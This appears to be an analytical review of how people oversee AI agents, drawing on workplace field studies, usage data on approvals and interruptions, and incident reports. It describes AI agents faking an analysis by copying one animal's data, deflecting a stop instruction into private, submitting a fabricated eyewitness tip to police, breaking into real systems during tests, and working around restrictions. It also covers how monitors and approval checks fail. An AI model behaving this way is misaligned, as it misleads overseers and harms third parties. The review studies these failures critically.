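The last of these fits the group chat best, although the students couldn't find out what the others were doing, whereas Team Agent's colleagues could see a reply and misread it. This could make a large group less of a safeguard. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84, about the same as for a bystander who is alone, although in the experiment the group's help would have come later. Members of a chat don't decide independently, because they all see the same reply. If one of them concludes from it that the problem is being handled, the rest probably will too, and adding people to the channel won't help much.

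The agent's reply to Hannah on Tuesday may have had the same effect on Dmitri. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a related diffusion of responsibility in teams of only AI agents. These teams were less likely than a single agent to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or deflect those they found.

A single participant's story can't show how common the effect is. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) contains the nearest measurement. In that study, 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other checked boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected and marked in red. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three rounds but missed five in the last. On average, people who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five, while people who worked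 alone found 4.2.

Both groups took their time and uncovered nearly all of each board. Cymek and colleagues therefore suspect that people who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. Another possible explanation is that the people working alone had more practice at what the last round tested, because they had spent three rounds finding unmarked defects. Relying on the robot was also partly reasonable, since it caught about 95% of the defects, whereas an agent's quick reply in a chat may not involve any checking at all.

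The company could test for the bystander effect by using its chat logs to compare how long people wait for a colleague's answer when the agent replies first and when it stays silent. Threads that the agent answers may differ from those it leaves alone, so for a fair test the company would withhold the agent's reply at random. In a third condition, the reply could end with "nobody has taken this on yet". If colleagues then answered as quickly as when the agent was silent, the problem would be the wording of its usual reply rather than its presence.

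### Feeling watched

An agent that works visibly reminds people that it reads what they write. One participant compared Team Agent to Big Brother. Another felt they had to be positive all the time or the agent would complain, and a third was alarmed when it privately rebuked a teammate for the tone of a sarcastic joke. Some people set up chats without it, for sensitive matters or to have a space of their own. One suspected that their team had been using its main chat less since the agent arrived, though nobody counted the messages.

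Qadri and colleagues point out that Team Agent gathered and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems already did, but that it also joined in as a colleague would. This puts an overseer in an awkward position. An agent that read everything and said nothing would probably bother people less, but they would also know less about what it was doing.

When people retreat to private chats, this affects the agent's work as well as their own comfort. If Dmitri had explained the clinics' spreadsheet setting in a chat without the agent, the agent would have kept blaming the software. Hannah might not have seen the explanation either.

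Experiments suggest that people react worse to being monitored by software than by a person. In Schlund and Zitek's *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (2024), 117 people thought up theme park attractions during a video call, believing that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring them. In both groups, the monitor sent a written message saying that they weren't producing enough ideas. People who thought an AI was watching rated their autonomy lower (3.91 out of 7, compared with 4.61) and came up with fewer ideas (6.2 on average, compared with 7.7).

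In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Schlund and Zitek varied who analysed the calls and why.

| Average autonomy rating (1–7) | An algorithm analyses the calls | A person analyses the calls |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate the employee's performance | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| To give feedback for the employee's development | 3.18 | 3.03 |

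The algorithm did worse only when the purpose was evaluation, since the small difference in the bottom row could be chance. Yet many of the people who mentioned Team Agent's coaching did not accept it, even though its developers meant it to encourage healthy conversation rather than to evaluate people.

The experiment and the deployment differ in ways that could explain this. Participants in the experiment read in advance what the monitoring was for, and they only imagined the job. Team Agent's messages arrived in the middle of real work, and one recipient couldn't remember anyone agreeing to them. The team's list of permitted contacts should have prevented that, but an administrator can add people to it without properly telling them. A remark about someone's tone also sounds like a judgment whatever its purpose. Even the best rating in the table is below the middle of the scale, so people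 felt less controlled when the feedback was for development, but they still didn't feel free.

### What the teams gained

One participant called Team Agent a "lifesaver". People used it to keep track of changing projects, handle routine administration and find connections between related pieces of work. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a participant had sent a month earlier and that was now far back in the chat. The lead approved the document. This kind of task is safe to delegate because the lead could immediately see whether the document was good.

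The agent could also redirect people's conversations and work. It suggested that a long exchange become a meeting, and it got two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. It also told one participant directly that their work had drifted from the team's plan, which the participant appreciated.

The same behaviour could also be a nuisance. Team Agent interrupted lively debates to offer mediation that nobody needed. A participant pointed out that when the agent proposes a meeting, two colleagues who never wanted to meet have to turn each other down. The agent could count messages and measure how fast people replied, but those measures can look the same for a good argument and a bad one. Its successes and failures both came from acting unprompted, so a team that switched this behaviour off would avoid the unwanted invitations but also miss problems like the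 buried bug.

### Persona, authority and who gives the instructions

People disagreed most about what the agent was supposed to be. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul", and one member trusted it more because it had a personality. A participant on another team refused to call it a teammate, saying that teammates are human, and didn't want it to praise them or act excited on their behalf. Others attributed its praise to language models' tendency to flatter.

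Qadri and colleagues think it is misleading to call an agent a "tool" or a "teammate", because "tool" leaves out that the agent starts work and hands it to people, and "teammate" implies that it can be held accountable for its mistakes. They propose treating agents as a new kind of non-human actor in an organisation. This is sensible, but a new category doesn't by itself determine who is responsible for what.

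An agent's persona matters for oversight. In one case, an engineering lead told Team Agent to stop talking in a team-wide channel. The agent replied privately that it appreciated the direct feedback but, as a team member, would prefer to hear such things in private. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings.

The lead had given about the simplest possible instruction to stop, and the agent responded by asking the lead to be more polite. Such a request may make people reluctant to correct the agent at all. It also moves the correction out of the channel, where other people would have learned what the agent was doing wrong.

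It was also unclear whose instructions the agent should follow. One participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. If Hannah asks an agent to answer customers' problems quickly and Ruth asks it to reproduce every fault first, it can't satisfy both, and neither may find out whose request it followed. Qadri and colleagues call for clear chains of responsibility but don't say how an agent should choose between two colleagues of equal rank.

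Anthropic has dealt with part of this in its Slack agent by giving administrators a log of everything the agent has done and who requested each task. The log helps a team work out afterwards why the agent did something, but not whose request should have taken priority. An action that the agent took unprompted may have no requester.

People also differed over how much authority an agent should have over them. Some disliked being told what to do by software, and one spoke of people feeling "babysat". Others wanted the agent to be less deferential. One wanted it to challenge people as a good program manager would, and another to chase colleagues about unfinished tasks. Several thought feedback on someone's development should come only from a person. But one manager could imagine welcoming a message from the agent about their own bad behaviour in the chat if nobody else dared to mention it.

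### Earning autonomy in steps

Qadri and colleagues recommend giving an agent little freedom to act unprompted at first and more as it proves itself. The idea came from participants, who compared it to the way a team gives a junior employee harder tasks after they do easy ones well. Team Agent could act unprompted from the start, and one participant said it "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space".

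Some teams had already imposed their own steps. One gave the agent only low-stakes tasks inside the team's chat, where people could correct it without much harm. Another suggested that an agent should show it can follow explicit instructions before it acts on its own initiative.

Requiring the agent to propose its comments to one person before posting them would have prevented several of the episodes. The agent would have wasted a few minutes of that person's time instead of a whole team's morning. But the approach has two weaknesses.

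The comparison with a junior employee holds only if doing one thing well predicts doing the next thing well. A participant observed that Team Agent was excellent at some things and terrible at others, in combinations rare in people, such as good debugging with no grasp of social norms. A team should therefore extend an agent's freedom one type of task at a time, because success at finding old documents is very little evidence that an agent will share new ones at the right time.

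It also takes a lot of work to establish a good record. An agent that gets one task in ten wrong still has about a 4% chance of completing 30 in a row without a mistake (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). To be fairly sure that the error rate is below 10%, a team would have to carefully check around 30 tasks of each type and find no mistakes. If people only glance at the results, the agent will gain autonomy because they missed its mistakes. An update to the underlying model could make the old record worthless.

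People who felt that their team had chosen the agent put up with its mistakes and experimented with it, while those who felt that someone had imposed it on them quickly lost patience. Qadri and colleagues therefore recommend that teams decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent. The interviews can't show whether feeling they had a choice made people more patient, since people who already liked the agent may remember having had more of a say.

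### Marking, permissions and rollback

The other recommendations concern the software that agents work in. Chat programs and document editors are designed as if every user were a person who can explain an action, take the blame for it and notice when it needs undoing. When Team Agent set off a chain of edits in a shared document, people couldn't easily trace its changes, reverse them or tell them apart from everyone else's.

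Qadri and colleagues suggest distinct marks for actions an AI initiated, permissions designed for agents, and a way to reverse everything an agent did in one operation (a "clean rollback"). They have not tested any of these.

A mark would show who did something, which is one of the basic questions of workspace awareness. On Tuesday, Owen would have seen from it that the agent had written the entry in the list of known issues. A mark would do less about the bystander effect, because a colleague who knows that the agent replied may still assume that the reply was enough. To counter the effect, the thread would need to show whether a person has taken on the problem.

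Agent-specific permissions would let a team allow an agent to read a document but not comment on it, or to file a bug but not tag anyone outside the team. Anthropic offers something similar. Administrators choose which tools and data its agent can use in each channel, and the agent's memories stay within the channels they define, so what it learns in a sales channel doesn't reach the engineers. Such limits would ease the worry about the chats of 20 and 1,500 people, but they wouldn't have protected the poster, which never left the team. A setting that let the agent open files but not post links to them would have protected the poster, but it would also have prevented the recovery of the design document.

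An agent's work is hard to roll back once someone else has edited it. If Farah corrects a paragraph that an agent wrote, and Ruth then reverses the agent's work, the software has to either delete Farah's correction or keep a fragment that no longer makes sense. It would have to show Ruth the conflict and let her choose. Rollback also restores only files. It could have removed the comments on the old drafts, but the developers would still have lost their morning, and the team would still have seen the poster. On Tuesday it would have withdrawn both the bug report and the entry in the list, but Owen would still have had to write to the second clinic.

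## Field studies of developers, scientists and tutors who oversee AI

Most of the people who worked alongside Team Agent had never agreed to check its work. Three other field studies from 2026 followed people who regularly checked an AI's work. Software developers and researchers in a biology laboratory oversaw agents. University tutors oversaw a chatbot that helped students with exercises, and read its conversations only afterwards.

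### How developers prepare, watch and review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 16 used agents several times a week or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, so the division of the findings into stages partly reflects the questions.

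Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some kept a file of standing instructions next to the code, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone. Many then drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer personally wrote the most important lines of code when the agent repeatedly failed to do what was intended.

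Developers found it hard to know how much to spell out for an agent. One compared instructing an agent to describing a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes code for exactly that trip, whereas an experienced programmer would also let the user choose how long to stop. Developers also felt they had little control over how an agent worked. One used an agent that another team had set up, and had no say in which model it ran on.

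Developers rarely watched the agent once it was running. The researchers suggest this was because most tasks were small and took a minute or less. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Afterwards they reviewed the code, which was slow because they hadn't written it and had to check after each fix that the agent hadn't changed anything else. How carefully they read depended on where the code would be used. One developer approved every line in a large shared system, because colleagues relied on the developer's knowledge of the code when they made decisions in meetings, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

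### Four rules of thumb

Nobody had time to review everything, so developers relied on rules of thumb to decide what to check.

| Rule of thumb | What it saves | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan shows what it did | Following its steps | The agent departs from the plan |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | Reading the code | No test covers the fault |
| A quick look will reveal problems | Reading everything | The mistake looks plausible |
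| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

The researchers call these rules necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That description is fair for a prototype, but the interviews can't show how many errors each rule lets through. The rule about tests is the easiest to check against other evidence. In the experiment with silent defects, the code always passed its automatic check, and participants fixed the defect in only 39% of cases.

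A test can also stop working without anyone noticing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal software training who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. She couldn't judge the code herself, so she relied on tests, automatic monitors and other agents that reviewed it. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if 10 of 50 checks crashed silently and the other 40 passed, it would show 100%. Another monitor wrongly classified a long job as failed and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

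Her remedy was to recreate a fault on purpose and see whether the test caught it. This doesn't require being able to read code, but it only works for faults that somebody has thought of. Ferris and Bonilla studied one person and one platform, and don't claim her methods reduced the number of defects.

The rule about unfamiliar subjects is harder to replace. One developer shipped a feature written in Go after knowing the language for about a month. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 10%, and their agreement would add very little assurance.

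### What changed by 2026

Agents now run for much longer than a minute, so the interviews may be out of date on how much people watch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026, in which 57% said they watched an agent's output and stepped in when needed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews, since someone who glances at the screen now and then could truthfully have given that answer. In the same survey, 69% thought line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, and only 20% logged or audited what agents did.

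The survey's main finding is that most developers often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely at the request. This was true of 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the code can't make up for careless approvals, because an agent that opens a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code it writes.

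The 61% counts any developer who often lets through even one of seven types of action without checking, and some of these, such as looking something up on the internet, may be harmless. The share was 21% for letting the AI read passwords and other sensitive files.

Wu and colleagues also found that how much freedom developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2%. In a shared workflow, one colleague might therefore supervise an agent closely while another barely supervises the same agent.

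Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise agents. The developers wrote plans that the agent could follow directly, which combined two steps that Sheridan had treated as separate, planning and giving commands. Any gap in the plan was therefore also a gap in the instructions. The developers also treated waiting as a separate stage from monitoring. One planned the next task while waiting, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

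After a run, some developers added what they had learned to files the agent would read next time, much as Ruth did after the wrong bug report.

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. Some developers wrote that a thorough plan let agents work for days without interruption. The researchers had picked the threads that were most informative about supervision, so the sample can't show how common this is. But the posts suggest that some developers now don't watch their agents because runs are long and they have other things to do, whereas developers in 2025 didn't watch because runs were short.

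### A correct answer from one fruit fly

The laboratory Passi and Singh visited studies how well agents do ordinary research tasks in computational biology. Its biologists and computer scientists write a task, run agents such as Claude Code and Codex on it under fixed conditions, then examine the results and activity records. Passi and Singh observed the team and talked to its members, and the quoted notes date from October to December 2025. The names below are pseudonyms.

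One task used video of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The team expected it to calculate two averages for each fly, then average those across the group.

The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers were close enough to the expected ones to pass. When the team reviewed its work, they found it had skipped the separate averages. It had taken one fly with a lot of data and copied its data for the others. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

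A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres per second with the light off, and at 13, 14, 14, 14 and 15 with it on. The group averages are 10 and 14. An agent that uses the third fly's speeds for all five flies also gets 10 and 14. If it uses the fifth fly's speeds, it gets 12 and 15, and understates the effect of the light by a quarter. An overseer who sees only the final averages can't tell whether the agent used a good method or got lucky. A table with one row per fly would reveal the copying, because the rows would be identical.

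Here the result was a false pass in a test of agents, which the team caught. In a real study, a claim about a group of animals would have been based on only one animal.

The episode also shows the weakness of the developers' first rule of thumb, because the answer looked fine and a plan that said "average the flies' speeds" would have looked fine too.

### How the laboratory steered and watched

Before each test, the team had to decide how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Short instructions gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while long ones added intermediate steps and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that long instructions might "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but long ones cost more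 to run, which Ryo hadn't expected.

An office has less reason to worry about giving the agent the solution in its instructions, because it wants the work done and isn't grading the agent. The difficulty is that somebody has to know the method and write it down. Ruth could tell the agent to reproduce faults only after she saw on Tuesday that it wasn't doing so.

Ryo checked work in progress with a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, a biologist can see in seconds, without reading a log, that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

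Other errors don't show up in the graph. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks right. Passi and Singh present the graph as an example of real-time monitoring, but Ryo was explaining a check to visitors, and the team didn't normally watch agents as they worked. The example is better evidence of what a useful cue looks like than of whether people can use one while an agent is running.

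### Responsibility without authority

Passi and Singh argue that organisations make users responsible for agents without giving them the means to oversee them. The company that builds an agent decides what users can see and control. The employer decides how much time and training users get, and whether they may stop the agent. Users have no say in these decisions, but they are given a pause button and blamed when the agent fails. Passi and Singh call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

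They want builders to let users click on part of an agent's output and see the steps behind it. They want employers to obtain access to the agent's records before adopting it, give overseers time for the work, and specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or order a rerun.

The laboratory offers little support for this argument. Checking agents was its researchers' project, so they had expertise, time and full authority over the agents, and nobody blamed them for anything. The fieldwork does show that oversight is difficult even under good conditions. The developer who couldn't choose the agent's model is closer to what the argument describes, but that evidence isn't independent because Samir Passi worked on both studies.

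### Eight tutors and 2,493 interactions

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where a chat-based learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down what the assistant should have done differently. One researcher attended the tutors' twelve weekly meetings. The researchers also ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

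Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. Eight tutors who each read the minimum of five conversations a week for twelve weeks would read 480. That is about a fifth of the interactions, if each was a separate conversation and no two tutors read the same one.

By the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. Their doubts were justified, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of their comments before letting them affect students. In week 9 the researchers changed the interface in five ways and, for the only time, used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

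| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting conversations |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community; tutors had already been sharing anonymised ones privately |
| Inbox with comments on the tutors' own reviews | Welcome, but they wanted comments more often |
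| Button to save a conversation for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Let tutors address specific problems, but students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| Revised instructions for the assistant | Showed tutors that their comments could matter, but they wanted this to happen continuously |

Seven of the eight tutors then gave higher ratings for how clear their goals were and how much feedback they got, and the eighth tutor's rating didn't change. The tutors' ratings for contact with other people and effect on others' lives mostly stayed the same or fell, although they praised the sharing page. The researchers suspect that the page made tutors notice what had been missing. The ratings are weak evidence because the study had only eight people, no comparison group and about three weeks of use at the end of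 a busy term. It also introduced six changes together, so their effects can't be separated.

All of these results concern how tutors experienced and approached the work. The study didn't measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, which would have been difficult because nobody had decided what counted as a mistake. One tutor marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The researchers conclude that an interface can show people where they disagree, but someone with authority over the course has to choose the standard.

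Some tutors liked the work best when they learned something from the assistant's answers. This makes the job more rewarding, but the researchers point out that a tutor who learns from the assistant how to explain statistics may become less able to judge its explanations independently.

### Timing, expertise and consequences

| | Developers | Laboratory researchers | Tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they oversaw | Mostly before and after a run | Before and after test runs | Afterwards only |
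| What they knew | Programming, but not always the language or library in use | The scientific method the agent should follow | Statistics, but not what the assistant was supposed to do |
| Who bears the consequences of a missed error | The developer, colleagues and the software's users | The team, and scientists who trust its tests | Students |

The timing of a review determined what a correction could still change. A developer who found a gap in a plan could fix it before the agent wrote any code, but by the time a tutor found a bad explanation, the student had already read it.

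Expertise helped most when people could use it to decide what to look for. Ryo knew that a fly's legs alternate and could turn this into a check. The tutors knew their subject at least well enough to teach it, but they couldn't use that knowledge to decide how big a hint the assistant should give.

High stakes evidently don't guarantee close attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause serious harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may use agents more heavily or have other safeguards. The developer who read every line for the sake of colleagues and the one who let an agent work freely on prototypes do fit the idea that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result.

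The tutors' position is closest to the one Passi and Singh describe, because they had a duty to correct the assistant but almost no power to do so. However, nobody blamed them for its mistakes, and the harm they reported was boredom.

### Work before the run, and errors nobody saw

In most of the experiments on finding errors, researchers chose the task, set up the agent and wrote its instructions, and participants joined once there was something to check. The field studies show that people do a lot of oversight before that point, when they write standing instructions, restrict an agent's access, divide up a task or argue about a plan. An experiment that leaves out this earlier work may underestimate experienced overseers, who would have prevented some of the errors they are asked to find. It may also overestimate them, because every participant starts with a well-defined task.

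Long studies can also show changes that an hour-long laboratory session can't. For example, the tutors mentioned their oversight task less often in weekly meetings as the term went on.

But people can describe only the errors they noticed. A developer who remembers catching eight mistakes may have caught eight out of ten or eight out of eighty, and an interviewer could not tell which. The team discovered the copied fly only because it examined a result that had already passed.

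An employer could estimate the number of missed errors by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer's 15 are also half of all the errors, there are about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same things, as they would if both trusted the tests or compared only the final averages.

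## Usage records and incident reports

A company that sells an agent can record every approval and interruption, from far more people than researchers could interview. Incident reports cover far fewer cases but in more detail, and they include errors that nobody noticed for months.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn these requests off for some or all actions. In February Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents built on its models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main figures. A turn here is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

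| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action through automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

The first row reaches 40% at roughly 750 sessions. With experience, people approved fewer actions individually and interrupted more often. Most turns gave them little to watch, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

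In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of individual permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Half of command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

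### Skilled monitoring or growing inattention

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and can reject a bad one before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts the study's text, describes "a steady accumulation of trust" and adds that some users may simply have been changing a default that never suited them.

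The other interpretation is that people got tired of the requests, turned them off and now notice less. This could be true even though interruptions rose. Suppose a new user sets easy tasks and 6 turns in 100 go wrong. The user interrupts 5 times, each time to correct an error, and misses one. An experienced user sets harder tasks, and 30 turns in 100 go wrong. This user interrupts 9 times and misses 21 errors. The usage record would show only that interruptions rose from 5% to 9%, as it would if the experienced user's agent had made just 9 errors and the user had caught them all.

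Interruptions are also not always corrections, as the designers who shared a canvas with an agent showed. People who disliked delegating would probably have quit long before 750 sessions, so the comparison may partly be between different people.

The 97% approval rate is just as ambiguous, since it would be the right rate if 3 in every 100 requests were bad and users rejected exactly those. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they examine plans more closely than single commands. They probably do, but they can also reject a plan because they want a different feature, which is rarely a reason to refuse a request to run a test.

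### A dangerous command among routine ones

Choosing between the two interpretations requires knowing which requests people should have refused. Anthropic paid a research vendor to study this with 1,053 professional testers, who worked with the agent in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

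Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the usage records, and it agrees with what developers told Wu and colleagues about their own careless approvals. But fatigue during the session can't be the main cause, since about 83% of people let the command through even early on. Some may already have had a habit of clicking without reading, some may not have understood the command, and others may have thought that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. The drop to 5% is also hard to interpret, because people who click without reading reach 50 requests sooner. Unless the vendor chose the moment of the switch at random, the late group may have contained more of them.

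Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

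The result depends on the kind of danger. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who understands it. The invoicing team's agent added a wrong sentence to the team's own list of known issues. Auto mode would very probably have allowed this edit, because it was easy to reverse and harmed nothing outside the team. Dmitri could have caught the error because he knew the real cause.

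Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The AI agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. Since only flagged sessions were counted, neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

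### The seller's interest

Anthropic published these results to explain why auto mode would become the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. The company's two accounts of its users are hard to reconcile. Its February study described users who had learned when to step in and concluded that models get less freedom than they can handle, whereas its August article described users who clicked "approve" by reflex and concluded that software should do the approving. Both conclusions favour an agent that stops less often, and Anthropic advertises that business customers in auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

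This gives outsiders reason to want their own figures, though it doesn't make the existing ones wrong. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it didn't check file edits. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant approval doesn't keep people safe. He also notes that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode withstands malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish measures of how well people oversee the agents it uses internally, and let outside evaluators monitor them.

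The new default also makes later usage records harder to compare with February's, because a user who lets every action through may now simply have kept that setting. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. That figure reflects how rarely the agent now pauses for permission, so we can't infer much from it about whether anyone is watching.

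### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Although the page described no suspect, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and submitted the form.

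The dates below come mainly from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

| Date (2026) | Days since the tip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | 0 | The model submits the tip, and the website's system marks it as spam |
| 28 September | 72 | Anthropic discovers the tip and stops the automated test |
| 7 October | 81 | Anthropic tells the police |
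| 9 October | 83 | The police and Anthropic make it public |

The tip didn't reach investigators because it was marked as spam. This was a lucky safeguard, since officials haven't explained why the tip was marked. The marking also alerted nobody. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that police looked for the tip only after Anthropic called them, though it had been in their records for all 81 days. The model had left the optional name and contact fields blank, and nothing identified the sender as an AI.

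A person finally noticed the cue in Anthropic's own activity records. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains that the company began searching its test transcripts in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff could have stopped the test at any time, but for 72 days, until they learned of the tip, they had no reason to.

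The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days, and reporting took the other nine. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*, a US official described a duty to report promptly as "not optional", but such a duty would shorten only the nine days spent on reporting.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed that day to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The tip doesn't fit this description, because there was no restriction to work around. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting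 forms. *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, a law professor's article in PhillyVoice, argues that the model treated these prohibitions as the only limits on its behaviour, whereas a human worker would have known not to invent an eyewitness account. Ruth's standing instructions have the same weakness, since each new rule covers a mistake that has already happened.

The parties also describe the event differently. Anthropic judges in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and the other cases had "minimal real-world impact". Based on the transcript, it believes the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police emphasise that an AI presented fabricated information as though it came from a person who knew something about a killing. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a detective reading the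 tip would have been misled whatever the model intended. *The Indian Express* overstates the case by calling the model a "rogue AI", and Anthropic's "minimal" may understate it by about as much.

Anthropic says it has changed its training, restricted its web tools, and built software that detects and blocks such behaviour. It says it has also dropped some tests or moved them offline. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if nobody is watching, but a team whose agent has to answer customers can't do the same.

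### An intrusion found seven months later

The tip was minor compared with four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found them. The last one it found was from January.

1. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a cybersecurity test. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it got into a real system.

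2. In July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. It found three other intrusions, which the company announced on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search missed a set of transcripts that included the January test.

3. In August, staff noticed the missing set while they were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. They scanned it and found the January intrusion, about seven months after it happened.

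4. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. By 9 September this had turned up no other case as severe.

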